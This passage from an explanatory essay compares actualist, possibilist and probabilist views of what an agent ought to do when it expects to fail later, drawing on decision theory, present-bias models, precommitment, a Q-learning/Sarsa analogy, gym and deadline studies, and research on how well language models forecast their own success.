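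So Zimmerman has no objection to weighing risks. He also allows for uncertainty about how good or bad an outcome would be, which ordinary expected value leaves out. His view, as Littlejohn sets it out, compares maximal courses of action, which no larger course includes, by their cores. The *core* of a course consists of all the attempts the agent can intentionally make in carrying it out. An agent ought, as of now, to do an act at a given time if and only if

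- the agent can now do the act at that time and can now refrain from doing it then, and
- for every maximal course the agent can perform that excludes the act, there is another it can perform that includes the act and has a prospectively better core.

"Prospectively better" means, roughly, better in expectation given the agent's evidence. The definition compares attempts because an agent may try and still fail. The professor can sit down to write, but he can't guarantee that he won't fall ill.

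Suppose there is a 10% chance that illness would stop the professor from writing the review however hard he tried, and a 60% chance that he would be well but put the work off. That leaves a 30% chance of a review, so an actualist values accepting at 3 and tells him to decline. Zimmerman instead evaluates the option of accepting and making every effort to write. Only illness could defeat those efforts, so accepting is worth 9 and the professor ought to accept. He would have to decline if the risk of illness rose above 40%. For Zimmerman, his missed deadlines could matter only as evidence that something would defeat his efforts, not that he wouldn't try.

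Littlejohn offers a counterexample in which the agent doesn't know why it would fail. You have to take a patient to one of two miracle workers. The southern road leads to Minnie, who would cure her partially (a value of 8). The northern road can lead to Max, who would cure her completely (36), to Minnie by a worse route (6), or to a town where the patient would certainly die (−300). Everyone who has gone north has forgotten which town is Max's and, not wanting to guess, has gone to Minnie. You are certain you would do the same.

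Half the experts believe that travellers forget because they give in to temptations such as drink. The other half believe that Minnie's agents muddle their minds. You find the two explanations equally likely. Since you will end up with Minnie either way, it seems obvious that you should go south and get 8 instead of 6.

Zimmerman's view appears to imply that you should go north. If temptation is the cause, you could resist it and reach Max, which is worth 36. If Minnie's agents are the cause, you would get only 6. If the two explanations are equally likely, the expected value of going north is 21, which is more than the 8 from the alternative. Going north has the higher expected value as long as there is more than a one-in-fifteen chance that temptation is the cause.

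According to Littlejohn, Zimmerman leaves out the chance of a moral lapse because possibilism would otherwise become actualism with probabilities added. Littlejohn is sympathetic to possibilism but sees no good way to repair Zimmerman's version. A possibilist could say that you have a conditional obligation to go south if you are going to give in, but your unconditional obligation would still be to take the road that will leave your patient worse off.

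### An open future

In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman deny that would-facts exist, though actualists and possibilists usually both accept them. They start from Helen Steward's idea that a free act settles a question that was not settled before. If it is up to the professor whether he writes the review next month, nothing today settles whether he will.

They conclude that "he will write" and "he will not write" are both false today. This is compatible with classical logic because they read "he will not write" as a claim about what happens in the one actual future, or in every physically possible one. That is a stronger claim than "it is not the case that he will write", which is true today. One of the two false claims will become true next month.

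Their argument against would-facts has a similar basis. Applied to a professor who has just accepted, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose it is true now that he has accepted, and true now that if he has accepted, he will freely not write.
2. Nobody can now do anything about what is already true.
3. These two truths together entail that he won't write.
4. So nobody, including the professor, can do anything about his not writing. But then he doesn't freely fail to write, which contradicts the first step.

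Cohen and Timmerman also ask what could make it true that an agent would act a certain way. If deterministic laws of nature made it true, the act wouldn't be free. If the future already existed and made it true, what the agent will do would already be settled. They find it implausible that it could be true if nothing made it true.

A defender of would-facts will probably resist the second step, since most participants in the debate think the professor has some power over which would-facts about him are true. Cohen and Timmerman note that their argument has the same structure as a well-known argument that freedom is incompatible with determinism, and that people persuaded by that argument have some reason to accept theirs. People who think a determined act can be free have much less reason to accept it. Their argument also requires that the future doesn't yet exist, which many philosophers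 of time deny.

### What probabilists require

Cohen and Timmerman replace facts about what an agent would do with objective probabilities, which for a free act are always greater than 0 and less than 1. On probabilism, an agent ought to perform the earliest basic free act open to it that has a higher expected value than any other it could perform at that time. A basic act (their example is deciding) is one that the agent doesn't perform by performing some other act.

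The professor's basic acts are deciding to accept and deciding to decline. The value of accepting depends on the probability that he would write if he accepted, but not on the probability that he will decide to accept. Cohen and Timmerman think the second probability may still affect how responsible he is for his decision. With the usual values, he ought to accept if his chance of writing is above 0.6 and decline if it is below, while neither is obligatory at exactly 0.6.

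Their own cases concern Stella, a doctor who can give her patient Bob two shots. If she gives the first, there is a 10% chance that she will give the second.

| What happens without both shots | Both shots | No shots | Only the first | Break-even probability | What Stella ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob stays ill with no shots, and one shot harms him | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 | Give no shots |
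| Bob stays ill with no shots, and one shot kills him | 10 | 0 | −10,000 | 0.999 | Give no shots |
| Bob dies tomorrow with no shots, and one shot kills him today | 10 | −9,999 | −10,000 | 0.0001 | Give the first shot |

When a single shot kills Bob, the expected value of giving the first shot is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10,000) = −8,999. That is far worse than leaving him ill (0), but better than letting him die tomorrow (−9,999).

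If it were a fact that Stella wouldn't give the second shot, actualists would say she should give no shots in all three cases, and possibilists would say she should give the first shot in all three. Cohen and Timmerman think actualists are wrong about the patient who is dying anyway and possibilists are wrong about the one who would merely stay ill. Probabilists can agree with the intuitive verdict in each case, using a single "ought" where hybridists need two. Probabilists also never require an act that is guaranteed to cause the worst result, because a free agent always has some chance of following through.

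So probabilists have to reject the original story about the professor as impossible. If he is certain not to write, he can't freely write, and he has no duty to do what he can't do.

### Is a high chance of failure an excuse?

Cohen and Timmerman argue that probabilists, unlike actualists, don't excuse Stella for being disposed to shirk. If she is certain not to give the second shot, she is *unable* to give it. They think this inability excuses her even if her own earlier free choices caused it.

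But that reply doesn't help with a professor who has a 50% chance of writing. He is able to write, and he ought to decline only because he is unreliable, while his diligent colleague, with a 90% chance, ought to accept. He still gets a free week because he is lazy, in exactly the cases that probabilism was designed for. This is probably the strongest objection to the view.

A probabilist might answer that the professor shouldn't expose his friend to a 50% risk, whatever its source. That is a good reason to decline, but actualists can give it too. Cohen and Timmerman mention another possibility, combining an open future with hybridism. The probabilist "ought" would then guide the professor's decision, and we could use a separate "ought" to condemn him for not doing better. This would answer the objection, but it would give up the single "ought" that made probabilism simpler than hybridism.

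Philosophers also disagree about whether free acts have objective probabilities. Lara Buchak and Leigh Vicens deny that they do, while Timothy O'Connor and Peter Furlong argue that believers in an open future should accept such probabilities. If Buchak and Vicens are right, the professor's writing has no objective probability for him to use in the calculation. He could use a probability based on his record instead, but that calculation doesn't require an open future. An actualist who believes in would-facts but doesn't know which ones are true can make the same calculation and reach the same decision.

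Actualists and probabilists would still disagree about whether that decision was right given all the facts. Suppose the professor has a 70% chance of writing, accepts, and never writes. An actualist can say that his decision was reasonable on his evidence, but that he ought to have declined because he would not in fact write. A probabilist would say that he was right to accept, because when he answered the invitation there was no fact about whether he would write, only a 70% chance that he would.

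## How does decision theory plan around a later self that will not comply?

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens' song, which lures sailors to their deaths, and still get home. But he knows that once he hears it, he will want to steer towards the singers. According to Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, earlier writers typically used the story as an example of changing tastes, to illustrate the difference between naive and sophisticated choice and the potential value of commitment devices.

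Decision theorists ask what an agent should rationally do given its preferences, not what it morally ought to do. But Odysseus is in much the same position as the professor, since the best outcome takes two steps and he expects to take only the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem as a series of choices that serves someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

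### The potential addict

Peter Hammond gave a simple version of the problem in 1976. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, presents it as a decision tree with two choice points:

1. A man can refuse a drug or start taking it. If he refuses, he has nothing more to decide.
2. If he starts, he can later stop while the drug is still harmless, or carry on and damage his health.

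At the first decision point, the agent's first choice is to start and then stop, his second is to refuse, and his last is to start and carry on. The professor's values of 10, 6 and 0 fit this ranking. But by the second decision point he will be addicted, so he will prefer carrying on to stopping.

| How he plans | First choice | Second choice | Value by his first ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts, expecting to stop | Carries on | 0 |
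| Sophisticated | Refuses, expecting that he wouldn't stop | None | 6 |
| Resolute | Starts, having resolved to stop | Stops | 10 |

The naive agent picks the best branch of the decision tree and assumes that his later self will follow it. The sophisticated agent works backwards. He predicts that he would carry on at the second choice point, so he rules out "start and then stop". That leaves starting and carrying on (0) or refusing (6), so he refuses. The resolute agent also foresees the temptation, but he adopts the best plan and keeps to it despite his later preference.

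Robert Strotz described the first two policies in 1956, for a consumer planning his spending over time. He called the second "consistent planning", and Hammond later named it sophisticated choice. Ned McClennen developed resolute choice as an alternative to it, most fully in a 1990 book.

### How the three policies compare with the ethical views

A naive agent takes the first step that possibilists require, but he does so because he wrongly predicts that he will stop later. If someone convinced him that he wouldn't stop, he would refuse the drug. Possibilists who share his initial ranking of the outcomes would still say that he ought to start and then stop, however sure they were that he would carry on.

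The sophisticated agent refuses to start, as actualists would tell him to. But by the second choice point the addict prefers to carry on, so sophisticated choice prescribes carrying on and doesn't treat it as a mistake. Actualists who assign a value of 10 to stopping and 0 to carrying on would say that he ought to stop once he has started, and would count carrying on as a failure even though they predicted it.

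Resolute choice looks like possibilism in practice, since the resolute agent starts the drug and then stops. Actualists would give this agent the same advice, because if he is resolute, he would stop if he started, so starting leads to 10. Advice to be resolute doesn't help someone who knows that his resolution will fail.

The resolute chooser also claims that adopting a plan gives an agent a reason to keep to it, which possibilists don't need to claim. The addict needs such a reason because at the second point everything else he cares about favours carrying on. Once the professor has accepted, however, actualists and possibilists agree that he ought to write the review even without such a reason, because writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth 0. An argument that plans create no reasons would therefore count against resolute choice but not against possibilism.

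### The report and the four Saturdays

Preferences change more commonly because of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now, than because of addiction. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) ask readers to imagine choosing on 1 February between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, most people are apt to put the work off.

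In their model, a person at time t values the present in full and multiplies everything later by a fraction β. Leaving out any other discounting, the value of a stream of outcomes u from t to the last period T is

U(t) = u(t) + β[u(t+1) + … + u(T)].

If β is one half, the two amounts of work feel like 3.5 and 4 hours in February, so the person prefers the earlier date. On 1 April they feel like 7 and 4 hours, so her preference reverses even though she has learned nothing new.

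O'Donoghue and Rabin use the model to compare naive and sophisticated people. Suppose you have to write a report for work on one of the next four Saturdays, and writing it means missing that day's film at the cinema. The films get better each week, so missing them costs 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday you write it, so only the costs affect the timing. You give all future costs half the weight of present ones.

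| Saturday | Cost of writing today | What a naive person expects if she waits | What a sophisticated person expects if she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | To write on the second, which feels like 2.5 | To write on the second, which feels like 2.5 |
| Second | 5 | To write on the third, which feels like 4 | To write on the fourth, which feels like 6.5 |
| Third | 8 | To write on the fourth, which feels like 6.5 | To write on the fourth, which feels like 6.5 |
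| Fourth | 13 | She has to write | She has to write |

On each of the first three Saturdays, the naive person prefers waiting to writing, expecting to write the following week. She ends up missing the best film, which has a value of 13 to her.

The sophisticated person reasons backward from the last Saturday. She knows that on the third Saturday she would wait, because writing on the fourth would feel like losing 6.5, which is less than the 8 she would lose by writing that day. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean writing on the fourth, and she would rather lose 5 at once than what feels like 6.5 later. So on the first Saturday she can safely wait, and she writes on the second, losing 5. Someone without present bias would write on the first and lose 3.

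The sophisticated person does much better than the naive one, but she isn't following actualist advice. If the halving is only a bias, the true losses are 3, 5, 8 and 13, and an actualist should tell both people to write on the first Saturday, because waiting would lead the sophisticated person to lose 5 and the naive one to lose 13, instead of 3. A possibilist would also choose the first Saturday, because its loss is the smallest. The sophisticated person still delays because she correctly predicts her later self's bias but doesn't correct her present self's bias.

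### Writing the paper on Friday night

Another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples does divide actualists from possibilists, although they discuss neither view. You have to write a paper this weekend, and you will miss a televised sports event whenever you write it. The paper will be better if you have a whole day for it.

| When you write | Value of the paper | Cost of the missed event | Value minus cost |
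|---|---|---|---|
| Friday night | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Saturday | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Sunday | 18 | 13 | 5 |

Saturday is best. But suppose you again halve whatever lies in the future, including the reward for the paper. On Saturday, writing at once would be worth 9 − 8 = 1, and waiting until Sunday would be worth half of 5, or 2.5, so you would wait. If you foresee this on Friday, you know that you can only choose between Friday and Sunday. Writing on Friday is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to you then, which is better than 2.5, so you write that night. A naive person puts the paper off on Friday, expecting to write it on Saturday, but ends up writing it on Sunday.

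This choice has the same structure as the professor's, with writing on Friday corresponding to declining and waiting corresponding to accepting. Waiting and then writing on Saturday is worth 10, writing on Friday is worth 9, and what would actually happen if you waited is worth 5. An actualist would therefore tell you to write on Friday, while a possibilist would tell you to wait and then write on Saturday. The actualist advice seems clearly better here, partly because writing on Friday is nearly as good as writing on Saturday.

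Foresight can also do harm. In a third example, you have a coupon for one film, and the films on four successive Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you. Now the pleasure is immediate, and again you halve future pleasures. The naive person skips the first two films because she expects to wait for the last, but she gives in on the third Saturday and gets 8. The sophisticated person knows that she would give in on the third Saturday. On the second, waiting would therefore be worth only half of 8, so she would take 5. On the first, waiting is worth only half of 5, so she sees the worst film, worth 3.

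An actualist who used the undistorted values wouldn't make this mistake. If the sophisticated person waited on the first Saturday, she would see the second film, which is worth 5 rather than 3, so she should wait. She predicts her later choices accurately, but her mistake depends on her present impatience as well as that prediction, so it would be wrong to blame actualism for it.

According to *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, a standard objection to working backwards is that it implausibly assumes an agent would act rationally, and keep trusting its own future rationality, even at choice points it could reach only by choosing irrationally. Actualists don't need this assumption, because they need to know what the agent would do, whether or not it would be rational. The agent's past behaviour may be a better guide to that than a theory of rational choice.

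### Can a plan give an agent a reason to keep it?

The main objection to resolute choice is that it seems to require irrational acts. When the addict reaches the second choice point, he prefers, all things considered, to keep taking the drug. It is unclear why he should act against that preference because he once made a plan.

On David Gauthier's view, as Gustafsson explains it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), an agent can have a reason to follow a plan if following it is better than what the agent could have expected without the plan. Suppose that even the addicted man would rather stop now than never have tried the drug. Stopping as planned is then better for him than having had no plan, so on Gauthier's view he has a reason to do it.

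Gustafsson replies that this comparison mattered when the man adopted the plan but doesn't matter now. The man can no longer choose never to have tried the drug. He can only stop or carry on, and he prefers to carry on.

McClennen answers that a resolute agent doesn't act against its preferences, because its commitment changes them. By the time the man reaches the second choice point, he prefers to stop. Gustafsson has two objections. First, if an agent has to replace its preferences to avoid a bad result, the original preferences still look irrational. Second, if the agent can change its later preferences just by adopting a plan, the decision tree should include this as a further option at the first choice point. Resolute choice then solves a different problem from the original one. The extra option might also have such serious drawbacks that the agent shouldn't take it.

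Gustafsson is mainly concerned with resolute choice as a defence against money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent wants to make, that leaves the agent with what it started with but less money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with C and $100, and pays a dollar each time to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C. He ends up with C and $97. Many philosophers conclude that preferences like his are irrational. A resolute Alex could escape by planning to refuse the trades, but Gustafsson wants to show that this wouldn't make Alex's preferences rational.

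Gustafsson considers six accounts of how resolve might work, and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments. On one account, the agent comes to care about keeping to the plan, so that "stopping as planned" is a better outcome than merely stopping. He thinks this is irrational too, because having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and the reasons for adopting it may have lapsed.

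This seems right about private plans, but by accepting the invitation the professor also makes a promise, and promises can give reasons even if plans don't. The objection is also less convincing for present bias than for addiction. On the third Saturday, the person who prefers to see the film may still believe that she would be better off writing the report. Gustafsson assumes that a preference at the moment of choice reflects everything the agent cares about. A defender of resolve could deny that a passing temptation is a preference of this kind.

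### Rabinowicz and wise choice

Wlodek Rabinowicz takes a position between McClennen's and Gustafsson's. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, he denies that a resolute agent must be facing a different problem. Such an agent, he argues, "is not a robot", because it can depart from its plan at each new choice and has to decide to keep to it. The problem would be different if adopting a plan and carrying it out were a single decision.

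He also denies that rationality requires resolve. People can influence their later decisions to varying degrees, usually more over short periods than long ones. This ability is good to have, and training can improve it. But whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when making it, so an agent that can't control its later choices may still decide rationally given that fact.

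Rabinowicz compares a person over time to a family with shared assets. Suppose a wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can get the wife to pay to swap x for y, then the husband to pay to swap y for z, then the wife to pay to swap z for x. The family has lost money and would have done better to coordinate, but neither spouse was irrational. In the same way, a person whose earlier and later selves work against each other may lose out without being irrational at any particular time.

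Rabinowicz's own proposal is "wise choice". The agent asks of each possible plan, "If I adopted this, would I carry it out?" It discards the plans it would abandon and, from the rest, adopts one that leads to an acceptable outcome. An addict can keep "start and then stop" as an option only if he is resolute enough to carry it out. The test takes into account that adopting a plan may change what the agent later does, which a prediction based only on its present preferences would miss. It is close to the securitist's question about what an agent can settle by its present intentions, though Rabinowicz is discussing rationality, not moral obligation.

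Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, still favours wise choice and locates it by two assumptions:

- *Separability*: what it would be rational to do at a later stage doesn't depend on what the agent did, might have done or planned earlier.
- *Reduction to Normal Form*: it makes no difference to the solution that the agent decides in stages, so it can treat the problem as a single choice among whole plans.

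Sophisticated choice assumes Separability, while resolute choice rejects it and assumes Reduction to Normal Form. Wise choice assumes neither. Like resolute choosers, possibilists rank whole courses of action as if the agent were choosing among them once and for all.

Rabinowicz also considers whether wise choice is only sophisticated choice with a fuller description of the agent's options. He concludes that one can redescribe it this way, but with drawbacks and limits. The choice of description matters little for the professor, who needs to find out either way whether he would write the review if he accepted and planned to write it.

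### Tying oneself to the mast

Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without relying on his resolve not to steer towards them. This is *precommitment*, acting now to remove or penalise a later choice that one expects to make badly.

Precommitment adds an option at the first choice point. Suppose that Odysseus values hearing the song and sailing home at 10, blocking his ears and sailing home at 6, and dying among the Sirens at 0. If the discomfort of the ropes subtracts 1, being tied up is worth 9.

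| First choice | Best that he could do next | What he would do next |
|---|---|---|
| Listen untied | Hold his course (10) | Steer towards the Sirens (0) |
| Block his ears | Sail home (6) | Sail home (6) |
| Listen tied to the mast | Sail home (9) | Sail home (9) |

In Odysseus's position, a sophisticated agent chooses to be tied to the mast, and an actualist would recommend it. But if Odysseus is able to hold his course, possibilism implies that he ought to listen untied and hold it, since that would save him the discomfort of the ropes. Possibilists would tell him to be tied up only conditionally, if he isn't going to hold his course.

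Hammond now emphasizes that the decision tree in the story grows as the sorceress Circe gives Odysseus her advice in stages. On this reading, Odysseus's difficulty is partly that he doesn't yet know all his options. The same may be true of the professor, who might think only of accepting or declining when he could also ask for a co-author or an earlier deadline.

Many precommitments penalise a choice instead of removing it. The professor might leave a deposit with a colleague and lose it if he misses the deadline. If k is the total expected cost of this arrangement, including the chance of losing the deposit, the break-even probability rises from (D − B) / (F − B) to (D − B + k) / (F − B). With the usual values and a cost of 1, it rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Suppose his chance of writing is 50% without the deposit and 80% with it. Accepting is then worth 5 without the deposit and 7 with it, while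 declining is worth 6. He should accept and leave the deposit, but he should decline if no such arrangement is available.

O'Donoghue and Rabin treat alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs, which lock up savings until December, as evidence that people are at least partly sophisticated, since a naive person expects to choose well later and sees no need to restrict her choices. In the coupon example, a sophisticated person would commit on the first Saturday to seeing the last film, because even after she halves its value for being in the future, it is worth 6.5 to her, compared with 3 for that day's film. The naive person wouldn't commit, even though she will later give in.

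A sophisticated agent doesn't always want to precommit. In the report-writing example, on the first Saturday she most wants to write the report on the second, and she already expects to do that. But if she had planned the day before, when all four Saturdays were still in the future, she would have wanted to bind herself to the first. So the timing of a precommitment may matter too, and it is best made before the temptation to put things off begins.

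### Q-learning and Sarsa

A similar difference separates two methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Both methods keep an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow if the program takes action a in situation s. After the program takes that action, receives a reward r and reaches a new situation s′, each method moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new target.

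Q-learning uses the value of the *best* next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′. Sarsa uses the value of the action a′ that the program *actually* takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The learning rate α determines how far each estimate moves, and γ determines how much later rewards count.

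A hypothetical program faces the professor's choice, with γ equal to 1 and no reward until the end. It has learned that, after accepting, writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth 0. Q-learning moves its estimate of the value of accepting towards 10, whatever the program does next. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 10 when the program writes and towards 0 when it doesn't, so if the program writes half the time, the estimate will average about 5. If declining is worth 6, Q-learning favours accepting and Sarsa favours declining.

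In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto compare the methods on a task where a program has to cross a grid four squares high and twelve wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. Every move subtracts 1 from the program's score, and stepping onto a cliff square subtracts 100 and sends the program back to the start. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimated value, but one time in ten it picks a move at random to keep exploring.

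Q-learning learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. That route would be best for a program that never moved at random. But this program makes some random moves during training, which give it a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each of the ten squares above the cliff, so it falls on more than a fifth of its crossings. Sarsa collects more reward during training because it learns a longer route, further from the edge.

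Sutton and Barto don't relate this result to actualism or possibilism, and the comparison is only an analogy. Q-learning resembles possibilism in form because it values a step by the best continuation. Sarsa resembles a probabilistic version of actualism because it values a step by the continuations that tend to follow. If the designers gradually reduce the random moves to zero, both methods learn the route along the edge, just as actualists and possibilists agree about an agent that would never fail.

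But the program falls because its designers make it move at random, not because it gives in to temptation. A possibilist can treat those moves as outside the agent's control, like the storms that cut off a professor's power, and recommend the safer route too. Actualists and possibilists would disagree only if the program could have stayed on course at the edge and chose not to.

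## Should an agent predict its own failure, and can it?

Actualists, sophisticated planners and anyone using the break-even probability need to forecast what the agent will do later. Making this forecast about oneself is awkward. When the professor decides whether to write the review, he treats writing it as up to him and asks whether it is worth doing, but to predict that he won't write it, he has to treat this as a fact about the world and look at his record. Some philosophers think he can't let the prediction replace the decision, and even if he can, his forecast may be too poor to use.

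### Treating oneself as an agent

Louise (2007), in *Moral Demands and Not Doing the Best One Can*, uses a decision about charity to raise the difficulty. Someone can commit to a life of extreme sacrifice for the poor or to giving a modest share. If she made the larger commitment, she would fail to keep it, and would end up giving only a modest amount after much guilt and perhaps irreparable damage to her relationships. The smaller commitment would do about as much good without the damage.

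As Louise describes the dispute, possibilists say that a person who can respond to moral reasons, and knows that she can, shouldn't decide on the assumption that she won't, because that is "to fail to treat oneself as an agent". Actualists answer that it is arbitrary and irrational to focus on the best possible outcome when it won't happen.

Louise then points out that other people are agents too, so if respect for agency forbids predicting one's own failure, it seems to forbid predicting theirs. Suppose two people are drowning and two bystanders could each save one. If the other bystander does nothing, it would be absurd for you to save one person and go home because the other bystander *could* have saved the second. So it can't be wrong in general to plan around what a free agent will do, and possibilists need a reason to treat one's own conduct differently.

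Control is the obvious candidate, and Louise takes it seriously. She cites Lloyd Humberstone's case of a concentration-camp doctor who is going to torture his next victim. The doctor surely can't reason from that fact to the conclusion that he ought to give an anaesthetic, because he ought not to torture anyone. But he can presumably give up the experiment now, so securitists wouldn't treat the torture as settled either. The case helps possibilists less when no decision the agent makes today will control what it does next month.

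### Baker's inconsistent principles

Baker thinks that both sides are right about something and that ordinary morality contradicts itself. It is committed, he argues, to four claims:

1. If your own psychology would lead you to do wrong in some situation, you have decisive moral reason to avoid that situation, even if you would do the wrong freely, provided you sacrifice nothing more important.
2. If you have most moral reason to do something, you are justified in doing it, unless you can't meet all your obligations.
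3. An act that would otherwise be wrong isn't justified by the fact that you would otherwise freely do something worse.
4. People like the professor can meet all their obligations.

The first claim implies that the professor has decisive reason to decline, and together with the second and fourth it implies that he is justified in declining. But the third implies that he isn't justified, because the only thing in favour of declining is his own free failure to write.

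Baker supports the first claim with an everyday example of self-management. Someone who often overeats shouldn't keep junk food in the house, even if keeping it and controlling himself would lead friends to visit more often. For the third claim, Baker adapts a case from a later paper by Louise. Sarah can prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it, and she would freely give up and run, leaving everyone to die. If she presses an alarm and runs at once, half of her colleagues will survive. Baker thinks she can't justify letting half of them die by saying that otherwise she would have let them all die.

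Baker tests whether we are condemning only Sarah's character by considering the tennis player who would punch his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A second player might have the same murderous temper but control himself and shake hands. We may think badly of both for their anger, but only the one who walks away gives his opponent reason to complain of rudeness. So there seems to be something wrong with walking away as well as with the temper behind it.

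If Baker is right, much of the argument between actualists and possibilists proves little. Each side shows that the other's view has absurd consequences, but when our principles are inconsistent, any consistent theory will conflict with at least one of them. This is a fair warning about cases like the mass murderer's. But the four claims may not be equally secure. The third gets some of its appeal from our wish to hold Sarah responsible, and an actualist might do that by blaming her for earlier choices while agreeing that she should press the alarm.

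Baker traces the conflict to our view of ourselves as both free and part of the causal order. He tentatively favours a revised picture, adapted from Gary Watson, in which the real agent is a person's rational capacities, and anger and laziness are forces that this agent manages with more or less skill. Someone is *strictly* free to do something only if trying would guarantee that they do it, and *loosely* free to do it if trying would give them a reasonable chance. The professor can then forecast his laziness as he would the weather. The loose sense is still useful to society, because holding people to account for manageable temptations encourages them to improve their self-control.

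This view also explains why possibilism seems more attractive in moral cases than in prudential ones. Other people can legitimately pressure the professor for his friend's sake, but similar pressure for his own good would be intolerable. Baker admits that the view severely revises what people are obliged to do and when others can hold them responsible. The professor must also ask whether he will *try* to write. If his laziness is also what keeps him from trying, very little is left that is up to him, but if not trying is his own doing, the original problem returns.

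### Resolving against the evidence

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić defends people who commit themselves despite evidence that they may well fail. Smokers promise to quit and couples promise to stay together for life, knowing that many people fail. A smoker who believes she will succeed seems to be ignoring the evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, her promise seems insincere.

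Marušić argues that when an action is up to an agent, she should settle whether she will do it by asking whether it is worth doing. A smoker can then rationally believe that she will give up smoking, even though an observer with the same evidence would doubt it. If she merely predicted her own conduct, she would be in what Sartre called bad faith. Marušić thinks she should still consider the evidence, because it shows how hard giving up will be, and this may be a reason to prepare, or not to try at all.

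This would let the professor accept the invitation sincerely. But actualists can object that his friend would suffer if he failed. Suppose he has accepted twenty such invitations and written four reviews. If that record is a good guide, accepting has an expected value of 2 and declining a value of 6. Even if he firmly resolves to write the review, his friend has no reason to set the record aside, because whether he writes it isn't up to the friend. A smoker who relies on her resolve mostly risks her own disappointment, whereas the professor puts someone else's book at risk. He should at least tell his friend about the sixteen reviews he didn't write.

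An agent can perhaps keep the two attitudes apart by using them for different choices. The professor can use the forecast when he answers the invitation, since he can't do the writing at that point. If he accepts, on each later morning he should ask only whether the review is worth writing that day. It would be bad faith to stay in bed because he had predicted that he would. Goldman's repaired principle treats later acts the same way.

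### Forecasts that make themselves true

Predicting failure can also cause it. A professor who expects never to finish has little reason to keep his mornings free, and he may give up after one bad afternoon. Let q be the chance he gives himself of writing the review, and let f(q) be the chance he would really have if he believed this. His forecast is accurate when

q = f(q).

Suppose he keeps his mornings free only if he thinks he will probably finish. His chance of finishing is 80% with free mornings and 20% without them, so either forecast would be accurate if he made it. With the usual values, a forecast of 80% makes accepting the better choice, worth 8, and a forecast of 20% makes declining the better choice, worth 6.

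The professor can't use his record to choose a forecast, since years of expecting to fail may have produced that record. Marušić's advice is most convincing in this case. An actualist can accept it here too if the professor can settle now that he will be confident and keep his mornings free, because settling this is one of his present options and leads to the better result. The advice doesn't help if he would finish one review in five whatever he believed.

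Confidence can also make failure more likely, because someone who is sure of finishing may start too late, while someone who is worried starts early and finishes. An agent that declines also gets no evidence about whether it would have succeeded. An underconfident professor who always says no will never learn that he has improved, whereas an overconfident one at least has his failures as evidence. The underconfident professor might do well to accept an occasional small job where failure would do little harm.

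### Gym members and students

In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier compared the plans of 7,752 members of three American health clubs with their behaviour over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit. Buying ten-visit passes at $10 a visit would have saved them an average of $600 over their membership.

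Gym members on monthly contracts paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a full year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the leading explanation is that people are overconfident about their future self-control or efficiency, so they overestimate both how often they will go and how promptly they will cancel. Paying a flat fee could be a sensible precommitment, since it makes each further visit free, but that wouldn't explain why the monthly members were more likely to stay.

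Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found more self-knowledge in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). They studied two sections of an MIT course that required three papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines, and students in the other chose their own, with a grade penalty for each day late. Students could have kept the most freedom, without penalty, by choosing the last day of term for all three papers. Most chose earlier dates, which suggests that they expected to procrastinate. The section that chose its own deadlines still got slightly lower grades than the other, about 86 compared with 89.

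The sections might have differed in other ways, so Ariely and Wertenbroch also ran an experiment in which sixty students proofread three texts over three weeks. The students earned ten cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those with a single final deadline found the fewest, and those who set their own came in between. So people can know they are unreliable without knowing it accurately enough to choose the best remedy.

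### Language models before they start

A language model's forecasts are easier to test, because a researcher can ask for a percentage, run the task and compare the two. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could tell easier problems from harder ones better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family.

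Forecasts can fail at calibration and discrimination independently. *Calibration* is how well stated chances match actual frequencies, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of success. *Discrimination* is how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

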